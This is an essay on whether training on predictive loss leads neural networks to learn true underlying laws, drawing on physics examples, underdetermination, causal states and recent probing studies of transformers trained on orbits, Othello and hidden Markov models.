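A law that takes only 1,000 bits to state might be learnable from very few observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made a bold claim of this kind in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that includes an argument: a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, though perhaps not the leading one. One frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

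In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that transmits a grid of 4,194,304 bits to humanity, at one bit a second. Scientists work on it for ten years and arrive at two leading theories. To guard against overfitting, they show students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. The first 128 bits of a second grid then favour one theory over the other. Yudkowsky argues that even these scientists extract far less from the bits than Solomonoff's predictor could. He does accept that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

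A bit of data helps us choose between rival laws only if they give it different probabilities. A single colour frame of webcam video, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits a pixel, contains over seven million raw bits, thousands of times the length of our 1,000-bit law. But the computational physicist titotal argued in a 2023 reply that almost none of the bits in such a video bear on gravity.

He grants that a superintelligence might infer from two frames of a slightly rotating apple that there are solid objects in three dimensions, because points near the middle of the apple shift further across the image than points near its edge. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. (Three positions give only one value for the acceleration, so checking that it is constant would take a fourth.) After that, each frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed.

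Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly approach each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, enough to move each one roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force several billion times greater. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the observer has to suppose that an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies far below the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

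Even an observer who guessed that masses attract would not know how the force depends on distance. Over a fall of one metre near the Earth's surface, a force that weakens with the square of the distance changes by about 3 parts in 10 million, and one that weakens with the cube changes by about 5. No webcam can measure the difference. General relativity and Newton's theory differ even less for an apple, by around one part in a billion. Astronomers distinguished the two theories by measuring a tiny excess in the turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

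Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable law from the start, so general relativity, in any form that a program can calculate, has some weight before the first frame. Yudkowsky's claim is true in this sense, but that has little to do with apples. titotal takes him to mean that the frames would make the theory fairly probable, and on that reading the bound supports titotal. When two laws give nearly the same probabilities to every frame, the ratio of their weights stays close to its starting value, so the preference between them comes almost entirely from the weights chosen in advance.

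Neither more intelligence nor more video of the same scene would change this. To measure the attraction between masses in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build an apparatus with a heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal ends by revealing that both pictures in his post, an apple and a field of grass, were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

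## What the loss leaves undecided

The laws of gravity that couldn't be told apart with a webcam differed slightly, and a good enough instrument would have detected the difference. In other cases, different laws give exactly the same probabilities to everything in the data, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. Log loss depends only on those probabilities, so the laws tie for the lowest loss, no matter how many more records of the same kind are added.

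### Conditions missing from the data

Suppose astronomers have recorded many planets, each moving at constant speed around its star in a circle of radius 1. They consider every force law in which the star pulls on each unit of mass with force krⁿ, where r is the distance from the star and k and n are constants. Setting n = −2 gives Newton's inverse-square law, and n = 1 gives a pull that grows with distance, like a spring's.

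A planet that circles at radius r with period T accelerates towards the star at a rate of 4π²r/T². Setting this equal to krⁿ gives

T² = (4π²/k) r¹⁻ⁿ.

At radius 1 the last factor equals 1 for every n, so the observed period determines k and gives no information about n. If we take that period as the unit of time, k is 4π², or about 39.5, and the laws compare as follows.

| Force law | n | Period at radius 1 | Period at radius 4 |
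|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square | −2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/r | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All these laws have the same loss on the recorded planets, so Solomonoff's predictor would keep their weights in the starting ratio for as long as it saw only those planets. But one planet at radius 4 would distinguish them. If its period is 8, then 8² = 4¹⁻ⁿ, so n must be −2.

This works because we assumed the law had the form krⁿ. If we add a term c(r − 1)(r − 4) to the inverse-square law, the new law fits the data at both radii perfectly for any value of c, and at radius 2 it differs from Newton's by 2c. A measurement at radius 2 would rule this term out, but another term could vanish at all three radii, and only the learner's inductive bias would count against it.

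The tie also depends on the orbits being perfect circles. If a planet's distance from the star varies even slightly, its path covers a narrow range of radii, and the exponent n affects where the closest approaches occur. From one closest approach to the next, the planet turns through an angle of 360°/√(n + 3), which is 360° for the inverse-square law, about 255° for the 1/r law and 180° for the linear law. Newton used the fact that these points barely move in the planets' orbits as evidence for the inverse-square law. A little variety in the data can therefore break a tie that any amount of repetition would leave in place. This helps janus's case because internet text is extremely varied, though variety only helps where the rival laws give different predictions.

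Another gap in the data concerns interventions, in which somebody sets a quantity instead of just recording its value. Suppose that two lamps, A and B, are each on half the time and match in 90 per cent of records. A might control B imperfectly, B might control A imperfectly, or an unseen switch might control both, with each lamp independently following it about 94.7 per cent of the time. In all three cases, both lamps are on with probability 0.45, both are off with probability 0.45, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.05, so the expected loss is the same, at 1.469 bits per record.

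The arrangements give different results when somebody turns A on by hand. B will be on with probability 0.9 if A controls it, and 0.5 otherwise. To find out whether B controls A or a switch controls both, the experimenter has to turn B on in a separate trial and watch A.

Passive records can sometimes settle such questions too. If B always changed a second after A, it would be hard to believe that B controlled A. Records may also include other people's interventions, and text describes many experiments, repairs and accidents. A model that predicts these descriptions well has learned what usually follows the kinds of intervention people write about. Janus's ideal observer, who has trajectories from every possible starting condition, would also have seen every combination of the lamps and the switch, if the record included the switch.

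### Different theories with the same predictions

Even complete data can't separate two theories that agree about every case. In Newton's mechanics, a force changes a ball's velocity from moment to moment. In Lagrangian mechanics, we compare whole paths. Suppose that a ball of one kilogram leaves a hand and returns to it one second later. For any path it might have taken, we can subtract its potential energy from its kinetic energy at each moment and add up the results over the second. The total is called the action, and the ball takes the path for which the action is lowest. (In general the action need only be stationary, which means that small changes to the path leave it almost unchanged.)

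Take the paths on which the ball's height in metres at time t is ct(1 − t), where a larger c means a higher throw. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, the action is

S = (c² − 9.8c)/6.

The action is lowest at c = 4.9, where it is about −4.0 joule-seconds and the ball peaks at 1.225 metres. A ball that stayed at the hand, or rose to twice that peak, would have an action of zero. When we compare all possible paths instead of only these, the condition for the lowest action becomes m dv/dt = −mg, which is Newton's equation for the ball. The two formulations agree on every prediction whenever the forces come from a potential energy, as gravity does, so scoring their predictions cannot rank them. They may still differ in usefulness. Physicists found the action much easier to carry over into quantum theory than forces.

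A theory can also match the data because it is very flexible. In Ptolemy's second-century astronomy, a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one, the deferent. Astronomers could add another epicycle to the first, and so on. *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (Hanson, 1960) proved that a finite number of epicycles can follow any repeating motion along a continuous path of finite length as closely as we like. Hanson illustrated this with triangular and square orbits.

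In the proof, a point in the plane is a complex number, and uniform motion around a circle is a term of the form ae^(ikt). The size of a is the circle's radius, k is the speed of rotation, and a negative k reverses the direction. Each additional epicycle adds another term. A sum of these terms is a Fourier series, and a standard theorem guarantees that for any motion of this kind, the series can stay within any chosen distance of the planet's true position at all times.

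For a planet that moves around a square at constant speed, the series is

z(t) = R [e^(it) + e^(−3it)/9 + e^(5it)/25 + e^(−7it)/49 + …].

The first epicycle is a ninth as wide as the deferent and turns three times as fast, in the opposite direction. The largest errors are at the corners. With the deferent and one epicycle, the planet misses each corner by about 10 per cent of the corner's distance from the centre. With ten circles in all, it misses by 2 per cent.

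Such an approximation never quite reaches the lowest loss, but it can get close enough that the difference hardly matters. If the epicycles are off by a tenth of the typical measurement error, the excess loss is about 0.007 bits per measurement. Gearhart (1985), in *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, calculated that fairly simple extensions of the circular models of the time, some with one or two extra epicycles, could have matched Tycho Brahe's observations, the most accurate that Kepler had. He concludes that Kepler's reason for abandoning circles was not an inherent limit on their accuracy.

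Epicycles that fit Mars are nevertheless a poor substitute for a law of gravity. They could have fitted a square orbit equally well, so we learn little from their success about how planets can move. Each new planet also needs its own radii, speeds and starting angles, whereas Newton's law, once we know the Sun's pull, gives the path of a newly discovered comet from its position and velocity. Like the force laws that fitted only planets at radius 1, the epicycles for Mars match the recorded trajectory but don't determine the trajectories from other starting conditions.

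### Is anything left to discover?

In 1858 the philosopher and historian Whewell recounted how Ptolemy defended his theory against the charge of complexity. Ptolemy argued that nothing we know about the nature of the heavens makes complexity there surprising, so we should explain the appearances as well as we can. Whewell then raised the objection that the real motions are simpler and that the theory was false as an account of how the heavens are built.

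A scientific realist would press this objection. Realists hold that science aims at a true account of the world, including the parts nobody can observe, and they usually count a theory's simplicity and explanatory power as evidence for it. The empiricist Bas van Fraassen, the best-known modern opponent of this view, holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable. He thinks we can accept and use such a theory without believing in its unobservable parts.

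Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics cause little trouble for realists or empiricists. Each equation follows from the other, so most realists can treat them as one law in two notations. It is harder if we add to Newton's theory the claim that the whole universe drifts through absolute space at ten kilometres a second. This drift changes no distance or relative speed between bodies, so no observation could test the claim. An empiricist has no reason to believe or disbelieve it. A realist has to say either that there is a fact nobody can know, or that absolute space was never needed and a better theory would leave it out. Modern physicists have generally chosen the second option.

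Epicycles give the realist a better example. Hanson points out that the Moon moves on what is basically an epicycle, carried along the Earth's orbit around the Sun. The Earth is at the centre of that epicycle and its gravity keeps the Moon on it, while there is nothing at the centre of Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so a realist will say that a predictor with only the circles does not capture this difference.

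Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars reflected a real motion, the Earth's orbit around the Sun. The epicycle's radius was 0.658 times that of the deferent, and the radius of the Earth's orbit is 0.656 times that of Mars's. Ptolemy found his ratio by fitting Mars's apparent positions, but the fit didn't show him that the motion was the Earth's, and he attributed it to Mars.

A low training loss is a much weaker achievement than the one van Fraassen asks for, although neither standard depends on what a theory implies about unobservable things. His standard requires a theory to be right about everything observable, including planets at radius 4 and lamps that somebody turns on by hand, whether or not anyone has looked. A model with the lowest possible loss on its training distribution may be wrong about both. An empiricist and a realist could therefore agree that such a model has more physics to learn.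 They would disagree only about what remained after it had learned to predict every possible observation.

### Causal states

Sometimes the source of the data has an inner state that the record doesn't show. We can see how much of that state a predictor can recover by using an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is always 0, and after a 0, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Part of the sequence might be 0100101000.

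There are 17,711 possible records of the last 20 symbols, but for prediction only the last symbol matters. All pasts that end in 0 give the same probabilities for everything that follows, and so do all pasts that end in 1. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced a name for such classes in 1989, and Crutchfield later developed their theory with Cosma Shalizi. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if

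P(future | one past) = P(future | the other past)

for every possible future. This sequence has two causal states, and it is in the state that follows a 0 two-thirds of the time.

A predictor that fails to separate the two states has a higher loss. If it gives every past the same forecast, its best forecast is a 1 with probability one-third, for an expected loss of 0.918 bits per symbol. A predictor that looks at the last symbol loses one bit after a 0 and nothing after a 1, an average of 0.667 bits. Looking at all 20 symbols does not reduce the loss further. An optimal predictor can keep a separate entry for each of the 17,711 pasts or merge all the pasts within each state, and its loss will be the same.

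A predictor may have to separate pasts that give the same next symbol but different later ones. In the repeating sequence 001001001, the next symbol is certain to be 0 whether the past ends in 1 or in 10. The symbol after that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a predictor that remembers only its current state has to keep the two pasts apart. A transformer has access to the earlier symbols at each step, so it could work out the difference when it affects the next symbol.

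These results partly support janus's argument. Every optimal predictor, however it works, must be able to distinguish pasts with different futures, so prediction fixes the causal states uniquely. Researchers have looked for traces of related structures inside trained transformers. But very different mechanisms are compatible with the same causal states.

One machine that produces our sequence reads the last symbol on the tape. If it is a 1, the machine writes 0; otherwise it tosses a fair coin to choose the next symbol. A second machine never reads the tape. It repeatedly tosses a fair coin to choose between two rubber stamps, one marked 0 and the other marked 10. Both stamps end in 0, so two 1s can never be adjacent. The probabilities are exactly those of the first machine, so we could not tell from the output, however long, which machine had produced it.

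An intervention could distinguish the two machines. Suppose a stamp has just printed its final 0, and somebody erases the 0 and writes a 1. The machine that reads the tape will certainly write 0 next. The machine with the stamps will print another 1 half the time, producing the pair 11, which its past output gave no reason to expect. Causal states summarise which futures follow which pasts when nobody interferes, so despite their name they need not correspond to causes inside the machine.

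Causal states can even outnumber the machine's own states. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and tosses it for ever. The only hidden fact is which coin it is. A predictor has to estimate how likely each coin is from the tosses so far, and each possible number of heads leads to a different estimate and a different forecast. After 100 tosses there could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 heads, so there are 101 causal states. The rule for predicting a process from its visible past can therefore be more complicated than the process itself.

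### Laws of text and laws of the world

As janus acknowledged, a page of text leaves out most of what caused it. An illness, a doctor's visit and the writer's mood that evening all shape how a diary entry continues, but the page contains only traces of them. A language model achieves low loss by learning which words follow which, so the rule it learns is primarily a rule about text.

Such a rule can contain a good deal of information about the world where regularities in the world show up in text. For example, a predictor that uses the usual interval between high tides, about 12 hours and 25 minutes, will predict the next entry in a tide table better than one that uses only the table's format. The written record of a chess game is an even clearer case. A reader can reconstruct the board from the full list of moves, and an optimal predictor has to distinguish between positions that allow different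 moves.

One reader of janus's essay gave GPT-3 the first two moves by each side in a chess game, and the model continued the game in proper notation. The moves were plausible for a while, but Black's thirteenth was illegal because it put the queen on a square occupied by Black's own bishop. The text after that move still looked like chess.

Most text resembles the diary more than the chess game. Janus points out that this has an advantage, because a simulation made of text has a far smaller state than the world it depicts. Details can be left unspecified until the story needs them. The doctor's coat in a generated diary has no colour until a sentence mentions one, whereas a real coat always has a colour, which can affect what happens even if nobody writes it down. A law of text that left unmentioned details unspecified could have the lowest possible loss and still be nothing like physics.

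The replies to "Simulators" contain a long dispute over which kind of law janus meant. One critic took simulation to mean predicting a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly, and he thought GPT was unlikely to predict text this way. One of his examples, taken from Yudkowsky, was a list in which each line gives a product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The person who made the list started with the primes and multiplied them. A predictor that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers, so imitating the writer's steps in their original order would not help.

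This example shows that text can present events in the reverse of the order in which they happened. The best rule for predicting the text then differs from the rule that produced it, even when the record includes everything relevant. The example also suggests that a text predictor sometimes needs more ability than the people whose writing it predicts.

Davis replied to the critic, "I think you missed the point." He agreed that language models are predictors rather than imitators and that they probably don't work by running a simulation forward in time. He also allowed that janus could perhaps have chosen a better word than "simulators". Another defender took the claim to mean that generating text from GPT is a simulation in which the text itself is the state of the simulated world and GPT supplies the rule for changing it. He thought it was a mistake to read it as saying that GPT contains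 a representation of the physical state of the Earth and predicts words by moving that representation forward in time.

The critic answered that the first reading was too weak to tell us much. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also explores a game state by state, and almost any system that uses its own output as input would count as a simulator. The defender replied that the training objectives differ. Given the first 20 moves of a game by the champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero can't be made to continue in his style, because its training rewarded strong moves. Training on predictive loss rewards a model for matching whatever behaviour the earlier text makes likely.

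This is a fair answer, since log loss does not depend on how a model computes its probabilities. Another participant's comparison with weather forecasting makes the same point. Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into many cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast from past weather and needs far less computation. It relies more heavily than conventional programs on the future resembling the past, so climate change might make its forecasts less accurate.

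A participant who defended much of the essay suggested predicting a base model's output by working out which real process most probably produced the text so far, and then what text that process would produce next. He accepted that this sometimes fails, since no model will factor a sufficiently large number just because the writer knew the answer. The critic thought the rule nearly restated the training task. He also objected that language models contain more knowledge than any living person has, so the process couldn't be a single human writer. The defender replied that base models rarely combine pieces of knowledge that don't usually occur together in one person's writing.

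The two of them did agree that one summary of janus's theory was wrong to equate the physics a model learns with the mechanics of our own world, though the critic conceded that models had probably learned much of that mechanics. Janus later wrote that the essay's claims were mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and that readers who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. That is true of much of the essay, but the passage on physics is easy to misunderstand because it moves within a few sentences from the laws of our universe to the "physics" of a set of training texts.

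## Whether trained predictors contain the law

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network that predicts well has also learned the mechanism behind its data, because we know that mechanism exactly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict orbits, then looked for Newton's law of gravity in its behaviour.

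### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The data totalled 20 billion tokens.

The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

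In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with this world model should easily learn any new quantity that depends only on the state. As with the lamp and its 20 switches, a few observations can't determine all the other cases, so how a learner extrapolates reveals its inductive bias. They turned this into a test called the inductive bias probe.

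1. Choose a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components.
2. Label 100 examples with that quantity and fine-tune a copy of the network on them, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of labels, starting each time from the original network.
5. For many pairs of orbits, compare how far apart the network's predictions are with how far apart an oracle's are. The oracle is a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

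The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. If it had been extrapolating from the state, its predictions would have been close together whenever the oracle's were.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on the force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. When they fine-tuned it on the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded points in our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions.

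| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| Oracle, every sample | m₁m₂/r² |

None of the network's formulas resembles Newton's law, and in three of them the force doesn't depend on distance. The search program could find the right formula, since it did so every time from the oracle's predictions.

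Vafa and colleagues say the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They call the samples galaxies, but each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. The network probably had one way of predicting forces, and the formulas varied because no short formula fitted it well. The network still failed to apply Newton's law, but the table isn't evidence that it contained five laws.

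The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the oracle received as an input. The recorded positions carried almost no information about that mass, because heavy and light planets follow the same orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this. On our solar system they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass, and in the larger experiment they revealed the force at two points of every test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is wrong. Missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

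### Othello boards

In the board game Othello, two players take turns to place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move can change the colour of discs already there. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. The networks learned the rules well enough that their most probable next move was nearly always legal. (The detailed results put the figure above 99 per cent for every network, although the main text says about 90.)

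The inductive bias probe again gave poor results. One score, for which 1 is perfect, measures whether a network gives the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an otherwise identical transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.708. A second score measures whether a network gives different answers when the boards differ. The trained transformer did worse on this, scoring 0.624 compared with 0.843 for the untrained one.

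Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. The predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour but exactly the right legal moves. In the inductive bias probe, all five types of network were also more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

The training task helps to explain this. Getting a disc's colour wrong may do little harm to the next prediction if it doesn't change which moves are legal. If the colour matters several moves later, a transformer can work it out then from the list of moves, so it doesn't need a complete board at every step.

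Other results in the same paper suggest the transformer had learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to report which colour had more discs, with a label at every move, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained transformer. The inductive bias probe used only 100 examples at a time, all from different orderings of one ten-move opening. The transformer's low score on the probe means it didn't readily use the board to learn a small new task, but it may still have had much of the information needed to reconstruct the board.

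### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had failed to learn Newton's law. They first blamed the division of space into bins. Each bin is represented by a list of 768 numbers, which is random when training starts. Neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

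Liu and colleagues searched the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained for a direction in its 768-dimensional space along which the bins lay in their true order. The best direction predicted position with an R² of only 0.86. In the network's coordinates, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. In experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

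Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network needs distances to compute gravity. This seems too strong, because they examined only the network's input layer and accept that the map could exist in a form their method would miss. The network also predicted positions so accurately that it must have handled distances well enough for that purpose.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with squared error as the loss. Their data were simpler, with one planet in each system and a star of fixed strength at the centre. The network was given 50 true positions and generated the next 50 from its own predictions, but without bins, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. They largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target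 exact, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the transformer without bins made better predictions than the best one with bins, whatever the size of the training set.

Even so, the network still didn't represent the force precisely. What finally made the difference was the context length, the number of past positions that the network could use. For a short interval Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

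r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends the path towards the star. The star's pull was the same in every system, so the current position determined the acceleration, and two past positions were enough to predict the next one. A network with 100 past positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue around it.

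Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to find out which method each network used. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. The researcher chooses the weights so that the sum matches some quantity as closely as possible. If the match is good, the activations contain the quantity in a simple form.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's parameters |
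|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The ellipse's parameters here are its length, its width and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The change from one pattern to the other was gradual between 2 and 100 positions.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. Suppose each past coordinate has a random error of 0.1, the amount of noise that worked best in one of their comparisons. The straight-line term 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) then has a typical error of 0.1 × √(2² + 1²), or about 0.22, in each coordinate. This is large for orbits whose average radius is around 1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the noise.

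The models with lower error therefore represented Kepler's geometry, and the researchers obtained a precise representation of Newton's force only by withholding data that would have improved the predictions. This counts against the stronger reading of janus's argument, that a network that minimises loss discovers the mechanism.

A good reply is that an ellipse exactly describes the orbit of one planet around a fixed star. Vafa and colleagues also left out the pull between planets and generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so their planets moved on perfect ellipses too. Newton's force law could not have predicted either set of orbits any better, so the data underdetermine the choice between ellipses and forces. If planets disturbed one another's orbits, as real ones do, no fixed ellipse would fit exactly, and a network could lower its loss by representing forces. Neither group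 trained a network on such data.

The two-position limit also relied on some knowledge of physics. It worked because every star in Liu and colleagues' data pulled equally hard. In the earlier data, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten, so a network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly a star was bending a planet's path. Its designer would therefore have to know something about the law before choosing the context length.

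### Examining a network without retraining it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to fine-tuning as a test because it changes the network's parameters and so can destroy the knowledge the test is meant to detect. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning greatly altered the activations in the network's deeper layers. The network reduced its loss on the new task by discarding quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five formulas contained a mass and no distance.

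Internò and colleagues instead keep the network's parameters fixed and fit a linear probe. They report that these probes recover the inverse-square dependence of gravity. In the best cases, the probes' outputs correlated above 0.90 with the true quantities, even in systems outside the range of the training data. When the test involved retraining the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

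They also examined networks that predict the next frame in simulations of a turbulent layer of gas, the outer layers of a red supergiant star and a supernova. For the turbulent gas, symbolic regression on a probe's readings gave an internal energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. This is only weak evidence that the network had discovered a law, because pressure was one of the network's inputs and the energy is a multiple of it.

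The networks predicted the supernova badly, and probes of their fixed activations couldn't recover the energy. But full fine-tuning produced energy estimates with an average error of 18 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the turbulent gas, although the margin of error on the supernova figure was very wide. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a network a relationship it hadn't learned before, as well as erase one it had, so a good or bad result after fine-tuning is hard to interpret on its own.

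A probe of fixed activations can show whether a quantity is present in the network in a simple form, while a transfer test can show whether the network will use that quantity when it learns something new. A network could represent a planet's distance from its star accurately and still, after seeing a few forces, fit them with a formula based on mass. Anyone who plans to adapt a network to new scientific problems needs to know how it transfers. But Janus's claim is about what training on predictive loss produces, so it is better tested by examining the unaltered network.

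Internò and colleagues reject probes more flexible than linear ones because these can learn to calculate a quantity that the network never represented. But even a linear probe can detect a quantity that the network doesn't use to predict. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change as expected.

### Belief states inside transformers

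The best positive evidence comes from small artificial languages. A hidden Markov model is a machine with several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state (or stays in the same one), with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a list of how probable each hidden state is given the tokens so far. If η is the current list and the observer sees token x, the new list is

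η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, starting in a given state, emits x and moves to a particular next state. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new list add up to one.

In the earlier example, a coin is either fair or lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The belief that it is the biased coin starts at 0.5, rises after one head to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64, and after a second to about 0.76. With two hidden possibilities, every belief is a point on a line between 0 and 1, and with three it is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the possible beliefs form a fractal.

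In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of such a machine with three states. They then fitted a linear map from 64 of the transformer's activations to the correct belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, although the transformer was trained only on tokens. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the map to belief states shuffled among the texts, it sent every text to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal didn't come from the fitting procedure.

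One of the researchers' machines produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer predicting its output can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Training on the next token had therefore preserved differences that mattered only for later tokens. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

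This looks like the opposite of the Othello result, in which networks failed to distinguish boards with the same legal moves. The number of states may explain part of the difference. A network has ample room for 36 belief states but not for a separate dimension for every possible Othello board. Shai and colleagues expect that a transformer trained on board games or ordinary language would have to compress its belief states, and they don't know what it would discard.

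A transformer can achieve a low loss without representing beliefs in this form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that predicts the three-bit machine perfectly, but a linear map can't recover the beliefs from its activations. Their finding is therefore about what training tends to produce. The experiments covered only machines with three to five states and two or three tokens, and didn't test whether the transformers used the beliefs to make predictions.

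Later work has extended these results to more complicated sources. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that, as transformers build up the pattern, the attention mechanism (which brings in information from earlier tokens) moves information around within the space of possible beliefs.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five machines in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each machine separately would take only 10. The transformer's activations settled at about 10 dimensions. When the researchers made the machines slightly dependent on one another, so that tracking them separately gave worse predictions, transformers still began by separating them and added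 the missing dimensions only later in training. Predictive loss doesn't favour this early separation, so the bias towards it must come from the transformer and the way it is trained.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar separation for two agents that respond to each other. The transformers in these experiments represented a belief about each agent, and their predictions depended on those representations.

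A belief state describes where the hidden process is, while a generative rule describes how it moves from one state to the next. If the recent tokens gave enough clues, a network could represent the belief state fairly well while learning little about the rule. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, designed an experiment that distinguishes the two. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with 95 per cent probability and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

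A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. Jerpelea also trained a control network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. A probe of that network reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the first probe recovered therefore came from clues to the current direction in the text, and Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. Before the first change of direction in each document, where that knowledge can't help, the two networks did equally well.

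Another of Jerpelea's results supports this interpretation. For each of the eight directions, Jerpelea averaged the activations over text from before the first change and tested how well the averages fitted a ring. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, although the ring accounted for only 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. For the control network, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. The transformer had thus learned something about the rule itself, but the effect was modest.

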